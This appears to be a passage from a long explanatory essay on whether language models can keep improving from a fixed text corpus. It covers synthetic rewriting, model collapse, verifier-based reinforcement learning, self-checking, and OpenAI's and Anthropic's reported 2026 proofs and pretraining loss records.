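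This method gets feedback from the corpus itself, because a useful thought makes the next sentence easier to predict. It offers some of the best evidence for the third premise, since a better model writes better thoughts and learns more from them. However, results from three rounds are little evidence about the hundredth. As with the burned mill, the feedback also cannot show which explanation is true, because the sentence about the bridge would be just as easy to predict if the designer had instead gone blind.

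In the experiment with 200 million tokens, Kim and colleagues tried a simpler version. They cut each page into parts and asked Llama 3.1 8B to explain how each part leads to the next. With 32 explanations per page, this worked as well as having 1.80 times as much text. That was the best result of their three methods, and it showed less sign of levelling off than rephrasing did. They were also more concerned with this method that Llama, the stronger model, was adding knowledge of its own.

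They give several reasons to think that the gains do not come only from the writer model's knowledge. A student model five times as large gained more from the same writer, although it was closer to the writer in ability. Rephrasing also seems to be a fairly simple skill, since several studies found that increasing the writer's size beyond a certain point brings no further improvement. The synthetic text lowered the loss of even an unlimited ensemble by at least 0.12, while self-distillation, which uses no outside model, did not lower it at all. But this last result could equally mean that the outside writer, Llama 3.1 8B, supplied something the corpus lacked, since it had been trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as its student.

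### When the writer has read only the same corpus

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest large experiment, in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*. They first trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a fixed set of web pages. They then searched the same set for pairs of related pages, such as a paper and a program that implements it, and trained the model to write the second page of a pair when given the first. The model then wrote new pages from randomly chosen old ones. Finally, they trained a fresh model on the old and new pages together.

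Ordinary training treats each page separately and so misses what related pages have in common. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are two pages about the same underlying idea *c*, the probability that the writer has to learn is

*P*(*d*₂|*d*₁) = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *P*(*d*₂|*c*) *P*(*c*|*d*₁)

To do this well, the writer has to infer the idea from the first page and then express it differently. For example, a page about Twitter's effect on journalism led to a guide to making money on Twitter.

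The researchers compared three ways to use the same amount of training: repeating the real text, replacing some of the repetition with synthetic text, and using far more real text.

| | 10 billion real tokens | 50 billion real tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic tokens | 75 billion | 125 billion |
| Average score on six tests, repetition only | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| Gain from synthetic text | 2.3 points | 0.8 points |
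| Gain from more real text | 5.5 points | 1.7 points |
| Fall in held-out loss from synthetic text | 0.097 | 0.004 |
| Fall in held-out loss from more real text | 0.196 | 0.027 |

At both scales, the synthetic text improved test scores a little under half as much as more real text did. This is good evidence that a model can get more out of a fixed corpus by writing about it. The results are weaker for held-out loss, calculated here from the perplexities on a collection of web pages. When the fixed corpus was five times as large, the synthetic text barely reduced the loss, and the reduction was about a sixth of what more real text achieved, down from half at the smaller scale.

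Adding more synthetic text also stopped helping beyond a certain point. With 10 billion real tokens, most test scores peaked at around 75 billion synthetic tokens, though the loss was still falling at 100 billion. With 50 billion real tokens, 250 billion synthetic tokens did worse than 125 billion on every measure but one. The total amount of training was fixed, so extra synthetic text meant less training on the real text. A longer run might have benefited from more synthetic text.

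The model also made factual errors in about 15% of its pages when it was trained on 10 billion tokens, and in 9% when it was trained on 50 billion, compared with 2% of real pages. One forum post complains that the staff at Café Lestat in San Diego do not know how to make good espresso, but the page that the model wrote from this post calls the café a stand-out and its baristas amazing. English Wikipedia has fewer than 10 billion tokens, so a model trained to write from it alone might make even more mistakes.

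The experiment was not completely closed, because an outside model trained to judge how similar texts are found the pairs, and the team compared different amounts of synthetic text on the same tests used to report the results. The team ran the cycle only once, so it didn't test whether the improved model would write better pages. In the thesis *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which includes this work, Yang describes it as part of "a small step" towards systems that depend less on human data.

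In other experiments, a model is pretrained as usual on a much larger corpus and then writes its own training text. Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025) found in *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation* that Llama 3.1 8B learned rare facts better by training on its own rephrasings of the source text. This shows that the model that writes the text need not be stronger than the model trained on it, but the skill at rephrasing came from elsewhere, so the result does not show that a fixed corpus can provide both the facts and that skill.

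In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained a model to write more useful notes. Their system, SEAL, has the model read a passage and write several sets of notes. It trains a copy of the model on each set, tests the copies on questions about the passage, and rewards the model for the notes that led to the best answers. They then tested the system on new passages, where the model had to answer questions without seeing the passage.

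| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own notes | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a stronger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, after two rounds of SEAL | 47.0% |

With practice, the model's notes became as useful to it as notes from a much stronger model. Learning to study could help the model with every later text. But the notes were judged using questions that people had written, so the improvement depended on feedback from outside the passages. SEAL is also slow because it trains and tests a copy of the model for each set of notes. As the model learned more passages, it forgot earlier ones.

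### Model collapse

When each model in a series trains on text written by the previous one, errors can build up until the text is useless. Shumailov and colleagues named this *model collapse* in Nature in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new training set of the same size, trained the next model on that set, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

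A normal distribution shows how this happens. Suppose the real data are *n* = 100 numbers from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The first model is a normal distribution with the mean and variance of those numbers. It generates 100 new numbers, the second model fits those, and so on. A sample always lies closer to its own average than to the true mean, so its variance is smaller, on average by a factor of 1 − 1/*n*. After *k* generations, the expected variance is

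(1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>

which is 0.37 after 100 generations and 0.007 after 500. The mean drifts as well. Each generation moves it by a random amount whose average square is the current variance divided by *n*, and these add up to

(1/*n*)[1 + (1 − 1/*n*) + (1 − 1/*n*)² + ⋯] = 1

The process therefore ends in a narrow spike, typically about one original standard deviation from the true mean. The last model is almost certain of a wrong value. (Dividing by *n* − 1 when calculating the variance removes the average shrinkage, but a typical run still collapses, because a few runs with very large variances keep the average up.)

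In text, rare things disappear first. If one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, a new corpus of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of leaving it out. If it does, a model trained only on that corpus won't learn the fact, and neither will later models trained only on its output.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that developers do not throw away their real data. In the example, let each generation fit all the numbers so far, including the 100 real ones. The *k*-th batch is then only 1/*k* of the total and moves the mean by a random amount whose average square is at most 1/(*nk*²). The squared error of the mean can therefore never exceed, on average,

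(1/*n*)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ⋯) = π²/(6*n*)

or 1.64 times the error from the real numbers alone. The variance hardly shrinks.

| Generation | Expected variance, old data discarded | Expected variance, all data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.985 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.984 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.984 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar bound for linear regression and found no collapse in small language models that kept all their data. This remedy suits a fixed corpus, which is always available. SynPro also gives some support for keeping earlier data. It recovered 79% of the gap between repetition and fresh text when it kept the synthetic text from earlier rounds, and 57% when it kept only the latest round's.

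Keeping the real data prevents collapse but does not improve the model. In the example, the first estimate of the mean, from the real data alone, is the best, and the estimate gets slightly worse with each generation. As with the coin's bias, nothing more about the mean can be worked out from the data, whereas a corpus has implications that a language model has not yet inferred.

The later debate is partly about what counts as collapse. A 2025 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in the literature. Some researchers use the term to mean that errors grow without limit, which keeping the real data prevents. Others, including Dohmatob and colleagues in *Strong Model Collapse*, also use it when adding data stops helping. For example, if a tenth of a sample comes from a source whose average is wrong by 0.5, the estimated mean will be wrong by about 0.05 however large the sample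 becomes. Extra numbers from that source could be worth adding to 100 real numbers, which typically give an estimate that is wrong by 0.1 anyway, but not to a million. This may partly explain why synthetic text helped less when there was more real text.

Most of the successful methods also avoid the conditions for collapse, because the model generates each text from an original document. But synthetic text can lose variety even in a single step. Yu and Xiong grouped web pages by meaning and found that only 42% stayed in their group after a model rephrased them, compared with 99% after they trained the model to be faithful to the originals. Before this training, the model's text was also more predictable than the originals and had fewer unusual passages. Training reduced these differences but did not eliminate them.

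Faithfulness matters more when a system writes from its own earlier text. A model trained to judge faithfulness rated 96% of the trained writer's questions and answers as faithful to the source, compared with 35% of the untrained writer's. If each generation wrote from the previous one's text at the 96% rate, and nothing corrected the errors, only about 67% would still be faithful after ten generations. Returning to the original documents each time keeps errors from accumulating, but it also prevents the system from using one conclusion to reach the next. Long chains of reasoning depend on earlier conclusions, so a system that produces them needs some way to tell which of its conclusions are right.

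## Gains from reasoning and checking without new text

Some conclusions are much easier to check than to reach. Multiplying 89 by 97 confirms that they are the factors of 8,633, and a computer can run a program's tests in seconds. A *verifier* is anything that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With a verifier, a system can make many attempts at a problem, keep the ones that pass, and build on them without reading any new text.

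### Training on checked answers

The simplest version of this loop is STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). As *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes it, a model answers a set of problems, a filter removes the answers that fail the check, and the model trains on the rest by ordinary next-token prediction. The improved model then repeats the process. Other kinds of reinforcement learning also make the failed attempts less likely.

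The verifier's judgement is one of two things that enter this loop from outside the text. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, and less when the outcome is predictable. If an attempt has a 5% chance of success, the verdict carries 0.29 bits on average, so 64 verdicts carry at most about 18 bits. When the verifier is an answer key, these bits can include facts that the corpus lacks, because the key contains other people's work. A proof checker only applies fixed rules. If the corpus states those rules, the corpus already determines every verdict, and the checker adds reliable computation but no facts about the world.

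The other outside contribution is the choice of tasks. A good problem set draws on someone's knowledge of which questions are worth asking and which are neither trivial nor impossibly hard.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems on any one try. If it tries each problem 64 times, the chance that all the tries at a given problem fail is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 3.8%. The 64,000 tries therefore produce about 3,200 correct worked solutions, covering about 960 of the problems, even though the model usually gets each problem wrong.

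What a model learns from its successful attempts depends on how they differ from the failed ones. Suppose the model uses a careful method on 20% of its tries, which works 21% of the time, and a quick method on the rest, which works 1% of the time, for an overall success rate of 5%. The careful method accounts for 84% of the successes, so a model that imitates the successes will use it on 84% of its tries in the next round.

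| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries that use the careful method | 20% | 84% | 99% |
| Success rate per try | 5.0% | 17.8% | 20.8% |
| Chance of solving an unusual problem in 64 tries | 93% | 40% | 3% |

The success rate quadruples in two rounds, but it cannot exceed 21% unless practice also improves the careful method. The last row shows a rare kind of problem that only the quick method can solve, and that method works 5% of the time. Training has nearly eliminated the quick method, so the model loses the ability to solve these problems even as its average success rate rises.

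### Sharpening or new abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found both effects in real models. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 indicates how many of the problems the model can solve at all. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one try or a few, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematical test, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 tries. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

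Lucky guesses do not explain this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. The results for programming followed the same pattern, and a program that passes all its tests is very hard to write by guessing. They conclude that current training makes a model better at finding solutions that it could already produce. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions extended the range of problems a model could solve.

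Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why the hardest problems contribute so little. A common training method has the model make several tries at each problem and scores each try relative to the others:

advantage = (*r* − *r̄*)/*σ*

Here *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *r̄* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation of *r* over the group. Training makes tries with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With one success in eight tries, the success has an advantage of +2.6 and each failure has −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens in 66% of groups when the success rate is 5%, and in 99% when it is 0.1%.

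Cai's team tested five models on three sets of competition problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. The team then had a teacher model write solutions to 20 problems at the edge of each model's ability, and trained each model on those solutions before applying reinforcement learning. Three rounds of this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the original models. A few examples can therefore help a model solve problems that it can't solve through reinforcement learning alone, but these examples came from outside the model being trained.

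*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), a smaller experiment, also mostly supports the sharpening view. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each. Much of the benefit of a short training run came from better answer formatting, but longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

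The effect of training duration is one of the main points in dispute. Cai and colleagues cite research in which longer, carefully controlled training extended the range of problems models could solve. Yue and colleagues left open whether models trained for longer would eventually overtake the original models. Their runs were short and used fairly small models, so they are weak evidence of a permanent limit.

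The distinction between sharpening and new ability is also partly a matter of degree. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even a program that picks tokens at random would find every solution given an astronomical number of tries. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps. If a model gets each step right half the time, its chance of completing the proof is about one in a million. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the chance becomes 36%. Training has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now complete a proof that was practically out of reach before.

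### When a model checks its own work

Many questions have no answer key and no proof checker, so the model itself may have to judge its answers. This can work if judging is easier than answering. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines a positive *generation-verification gap* as a case where

Acc<sub>ver</sub> > Acc<sub>gen</sub>

Acc<sub>gen</sub> is the chance that a single answer from the model is correct, and Acc<sub>ver</sub> is the chance that the answer the verifier picks from several candidates is correct. If Acc<sub>ver</sub> is higher than Acc<sub>gen</sub>, training the model on the picked answers should help.

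*Mind the Gap* (2024) describes two ways the process can fail. If the model gives the same answer every time, there is nothing to choose between. If its judgement is so poor that it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, choosing does not help. Better judgement can bring large gains. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are right, and it accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 32% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepted only 1% of the wrong ones, 83% would be right.

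The simplest way for a model to judge its own answers is to take a majority vote among them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* found that voting beat single answers on three of its test sets. Whether voting helps depends on the kind of errors the model makes. If a model is right 60% of the time on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 40% of the time on the other half, a vote among five answers is right 68% of the time on the first half and 32% on the second. The average is 50%, the same as without voting. Training on these votes would make the model more confident on every question without making it more accurate. Voting does better when the wrong answers vary, because the right answer can then win with less than half of the votes.

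Shared errors caused NELL's cross-checks and Krestnikov's models to fail in the same way. A model that learned a falsehood from its corpus will probably fail to catch it when checking its own answers.

Training tends to close the gap between a model's single answers and the ones it would pick from many, which leaves less to learn from picking. Progress then stalls until the model can evaluate answers more accurately, through harder checks, more computation or information from elsewhere.

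### Tasks made from ordinary text

A corpus can be used to check a model's reasoning. Ruan and colleagues, for example, favoured thoughts that made a passage easier to predict. Several other methods from 2025 use the same kind of feedback to turn plain text into reasoning problems.

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model reads the start of a passage, writes out some reasoning and then predicts the next token. It receives a reward if the prediction matches the text. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) trains the model to predict the next segment of text instead of a single token. Neither method needs people to write questions or label answers.

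*RLP* (2025) gives partial credit. It compares the probability of the true next token with and without the reasoning:

reward = log *P*(next token | text and reasoning) − log *P*(next token | text)

If the reasoning raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is 0.92. If it lowers it to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. The probability without reasoning comes from a slowly updated copy of the model, so the model cannot easily increase its reward by getting worse at predicting without reasoning. Every position in the text provides a reward, whereas a mathematics problem provides only one at the end.

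These methods supply many tasks but require a lot of computation. An encyclopedia of 5 billion tokens contains about 5 billion next-token problems. Eight attempts at each, with 200 tokens of reasoning per attempt, would require generating 8 trillion tokens, 1,600 times the length of the encyclopedia. Much of this would be wasted on tokens that are easy to predict without reasoning, such as the second half of a common phrase, or that reasoning can't help predict, such as a stranger's surname. Like ordinary training, these methods also reward a model for reproducing the text's errors.

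In *SPICE* (2025), a single model plays two roles. As the Challenger, it reads a document and writes a question meant to be hard. As the Reasoner, it has to answer the question without seeing the document. Training improves both roles, so the questions can become harder as the answers get better.

Hiding the document from the Reasoner creates a generation-verification gap even though the same model acts as both Challenger and Reasoner. For example, a Challenger that has read an article about a bridge can ask how much load each cable carries and take the answer from the article, while the Reasoner has to work it out from general knowledge and the figures in the question. This protects against shared mistakes better than a vote does, because the answer comes from the document instead of the model, but it cannot correct errors in the document.

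*SPICE* describes the corpus as an external source of feedback for continued improvement. With a fixed corpus, that source is finite. The Challenger can write any number of questions, but the further a question goes beyond what the document states, the more its answer depends on the Challenger's own reasoning, and the quality of the feedback again depends on the model's judgement.

### New conclusions from old writings

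The best-known example of a discovery made by reading alone is from 1986. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed a connection between two groups of medical papers that did not cite each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and its platelets less likely to clump. The other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose their blood supply in the cold, tend to have unusually viscous blood and platelets that clump easily. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help these patients, an idea that followed from published findings but that apparently nobody had published.

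This has the same form as a two-hop question, with blood viscosity as the connecting step. But the facts here are tendencies, so the conclusion is only a plausible guess. The papers that suggested the treatment could not show whether it worked, and finding out took a trial with patients.

Researchers can test a machine on this kind of discovery by giving it only papers published before a certain date and checking its predictions against later ones. Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues published such a test in Nature in 2019, using about 3.3 million abstracts, mostly from materials science. Their program learned only which words tend to appear in similar contexts. It then ranked materials by how closely their names were associated with the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. Using only older abstracts, it picked out materials that researchers studied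 as thermoelectrics years later.

That is good evidence that old papers contain unused clues, although later research on a material does not show that it works well. Swanson's example is now a poor test for language models because their training data probably describes it many times.

A learner with a fixed corpus could set itself similar tests by hiding the later papers and trying to predict them from the earlier ones. This would teach it which kinds of connection tend to be correct. But it would get no feedback on its predictions about what comes after the last paper, and only those predictions would be new.

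### The proofs of autumn 2026

In mathematics, a system can check a new conclusion without further observation. Two results from autumn 2026 show how much can follow from known premises.

The first is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how closely the prime numbers follow their expected pattern. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The journalist Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

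Alpöge contributed important guidance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's account of combining two ideas from a simpler setting and steering the work towards the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" Alpöge near the end, with dozens of surprising suggestions, such as how long a certain chain of constructions should be. The timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November, so the work also used new text, though the theorem announced in October itself follows from old axioms. A 2026 post on the blog Grey Enlightenment, which argues that an ordinary $200-a-month subscription could not have produced the proof, points out that Alpöge did not disclose how much computing power the work took.

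Checking the proof was fast by comparison. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the tests that Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, ran on the day of the release. All 175,187 parts of the proof compiled without errors, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

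A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement means what they intended. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and that two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Two of the checking programs also come with proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The communities certified the result as correct the day after the release.

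The second result concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* switches and a list of rules. Each rule names a position for three of the switches and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its named position. The question is whether some setting of the switches satisfies all the rules. Trying every setting takes up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that even the best method needs time that grows exponentially with *n*.

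In October 2026, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI separately refuted it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than *n*. An internal Claude model wrote 14 million tokens, or roughly 10 million words, to find the core of the algorithm with no human input. That figure excludes the far larger amount of computation used to train the model. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and a Lean version of the proof confirms the result.

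Understanding took more human work than finding or checking. According to the page for Anthropic's paper, people understand only "some parts" of it. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that OpenAI asked the MIT computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead an outside group to study and verify its result. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, and the group produced a clearer one before publication.

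A major theoretical result can also leave practical ability unchanged. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting of the variables unless the puzzle has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a puzzle. The refutation removes the basis for many proofs that other problems are hard, but the algorithm will not solve any actual puzzle faster.

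These results are strong evidence for the first premise of the rereading argument in mathematics. The mathematical premises were available to everyone, and for decades they had implied conclusions that nobody could reach. As the theory of deduction predicts, computation made those conclusions usable without any new observations. The results are weaker evidence that a system could make such gains by rereading alone, because these models had trained on vast amounts of text, people had built the verifiers, and an expert had chosen the direction for the Riemann hypothesis work.

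### Work that is hard to check

Most questions have no equivalent of a proof checker. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, so the result describes current systems and not a fixed limit.

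Commentators disagree about how far the success in mathematics will spread. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything with a definite test, including improvements to AI itself. Kai Williams thinks the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that such a system might still struggle to plan a wedding. The two views are compatible if many valuable tasks have no definite test.

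Weak checking greatly slows the loop. Suppose 5% of a system's research papers are sound, and a reviewer accepts 60% of the sound papers and 40% of the others. Only about 7% of the accepted papers are then sound, so a system that trains on them learns mostly from unsound work that looks convincing.

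## Loss and ability in the largest models, 2022 to 2026

Most of the experiments on repeated, filtered and rewritten text used small models and measured results mainly by loss, so they do not show whether loss is still falling in the largest models or how closely ability follows it. Developers rarely publish the figures that would answer these questions, but OpenAI released its record in November 2026, and Anthropic replied with its own in December.

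### OpenAI's record

OpenAI measured 13 of its base models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of held-out text from its own codebase, according to Cotra and Denain's (2026) analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, explains that OpenAI used private code because public tests often leak into the web pages that models train on, so a model may do well on them from memory. OpenAI deliberately keeps this code out of training.

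The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. OpenAI calls the loss "log-perplexity". The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model | Year | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
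|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Most of the fall in loss came in two periods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, in early 2026. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the record as confirmation that pretraining still brings gains, but would like to see the same losses plotted against the computation used. That would show whether newer models learn more from each unit of computation or just use more of it.

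### The claimed link to new abilities

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor. Any predictor can be used to compress text by assigning short bit strings to likely tokens and long ones to unlikely tokens. Dividing the loss by ln 2 gives the average number of bits needed per token. A million tokens of OpenAI's code would compress to about 1.43 million bits at GPT-3.5's loss and about 1.10 million at a loss of 0.76. To save those bits, the model must have learned more about how the code works.

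Pachocki believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

Earlier research on smaller models partly supports this. Du et al. (2024) tested models on 12 datasets at many points in training and found that loss predicted performance regardless of model size or the amount of training text. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, which was the same for all of those tasks.

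However, researchers find such thresholds only after models have crossed them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki does not know what will appear at a loss of 0.70. OpenAI's recent models also go through extensive reinforcement learning after pretraining, so researchers cannot tell from the record how much of the models' mathematical ability came from the lower loss.

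### Anthropic's record

In response, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the losses of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The capability scores in the table, which 机器之心 also reports, come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number.

| Model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
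|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

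These losses are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, which are far higher, because the two companies used different text and different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. For example, if two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100, but one reads it as 100 tokens and the other as 140, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.71.

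Whether the fall in Anthropic's loss has accelerated depends on which models one counts. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Claude Mythos Preview, which had a loss of 0.250 in April 2026. Since then it has fallen by at most about 0.03 a year among released models, or 0.043 if the unreleased November model is included. The higher rate is partly an artefact, because it compares an unreleased model in November with one released in April, which Anthropic must have finished some time earlier. METR also sees a less distinct acceleration at Anthropic than at OpenAI, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

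### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, the loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70, the top of Pachocki's window, in about two and a half months.

The ratio is uncertain, partly because the loss did not fall steadily before 2026. It fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, more than the first line gives for three years. Techkoll reports that METR's estimates range from four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend.

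Standard scaling laws suggest that the fall should slow down. Let *R* be the part of the loss above the irreducible loss. If *R* falls as a power *γ* of the computation used in training, and computation grows by a factor *g* each year, then

rate of fall = *γR* ln *g*

The rate falls as *R* shrinks. For the rate to be seven times as high at a given moment, ln *g* must be seven times as large, so the old growth factor must be raised to the seventh power. Computation that had been growing fivefold a year would have to grow about 78,000-fold a year, while computation that had been growing 1.5-fold would have to grow only about 17-fold. The size of the break therefore depends as much on the pace of progress before 2026 as on the later pace. This calculation treats a method that needs half as much computation for the same loss as a doubling of computation.

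The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, bases an explanation on that slow start. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could apply all of that research together and use computing power that it had not been able to use well before. Outsiders estimate that a large training run takes three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra leave enough time for further runs. gw does not claim to be certain of this explanation, but considers it the default that any alternative has to improve on. It would also explain why the break was less distinct at Anthropic, whose models' loss, according to METR, had kept falling before 2026.

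Better algorithms are another possible explanation. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer. Kaplan says better algorithms now matter more for capability than the size of a training run. AI may have helped find them, and Pachocki thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, is conceivable as early as 2027. But a faster fall in loss is not by itself evidence that AI helped, since human research released all at once would produce the same pattern.

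The training text may also have become better, or more like the test. Newer models train on more code, and OpenAI's test consists of code. The researcher Ivanov compared open models' losses on code, web text and a third mixture, and found that the three correlated strongly. A greater focus on code is therefore less likely to explain the whole break, although OpenAI's models may differ from open ones.

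A change of tokenizer could distort the earlier part of the record. Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would appear to have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. Progress in 2024 would have been greater than it appears, and the difference between 2024 and 2026 would be smaller. But the 2024 tokenizer change cannot have caused the fall in 2026.

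The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out set is small. Chance alone probably didn't cause it. Loss fell by 0.115 from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. By the same calculation as for the NanoGPT Slowrun, chance would shift the difference between two models by only about 0.003, even if the set had just 100,000 tokens. Errors on neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true margin is wider, but it would have to be more than thirty times as wide to explain the fall. A more serious possibility is that the small test set happens to resemble the newer training text, which would favour all the recent models in the same way.

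### What the records show about a fixed corpus

The training text, computation and methods all changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the losses alone don't show how much each change contributed. They do show that pretraining had not reached a general plateau, since OpenAI's loss fell by more than 0.1 after barely moving for almost three years.

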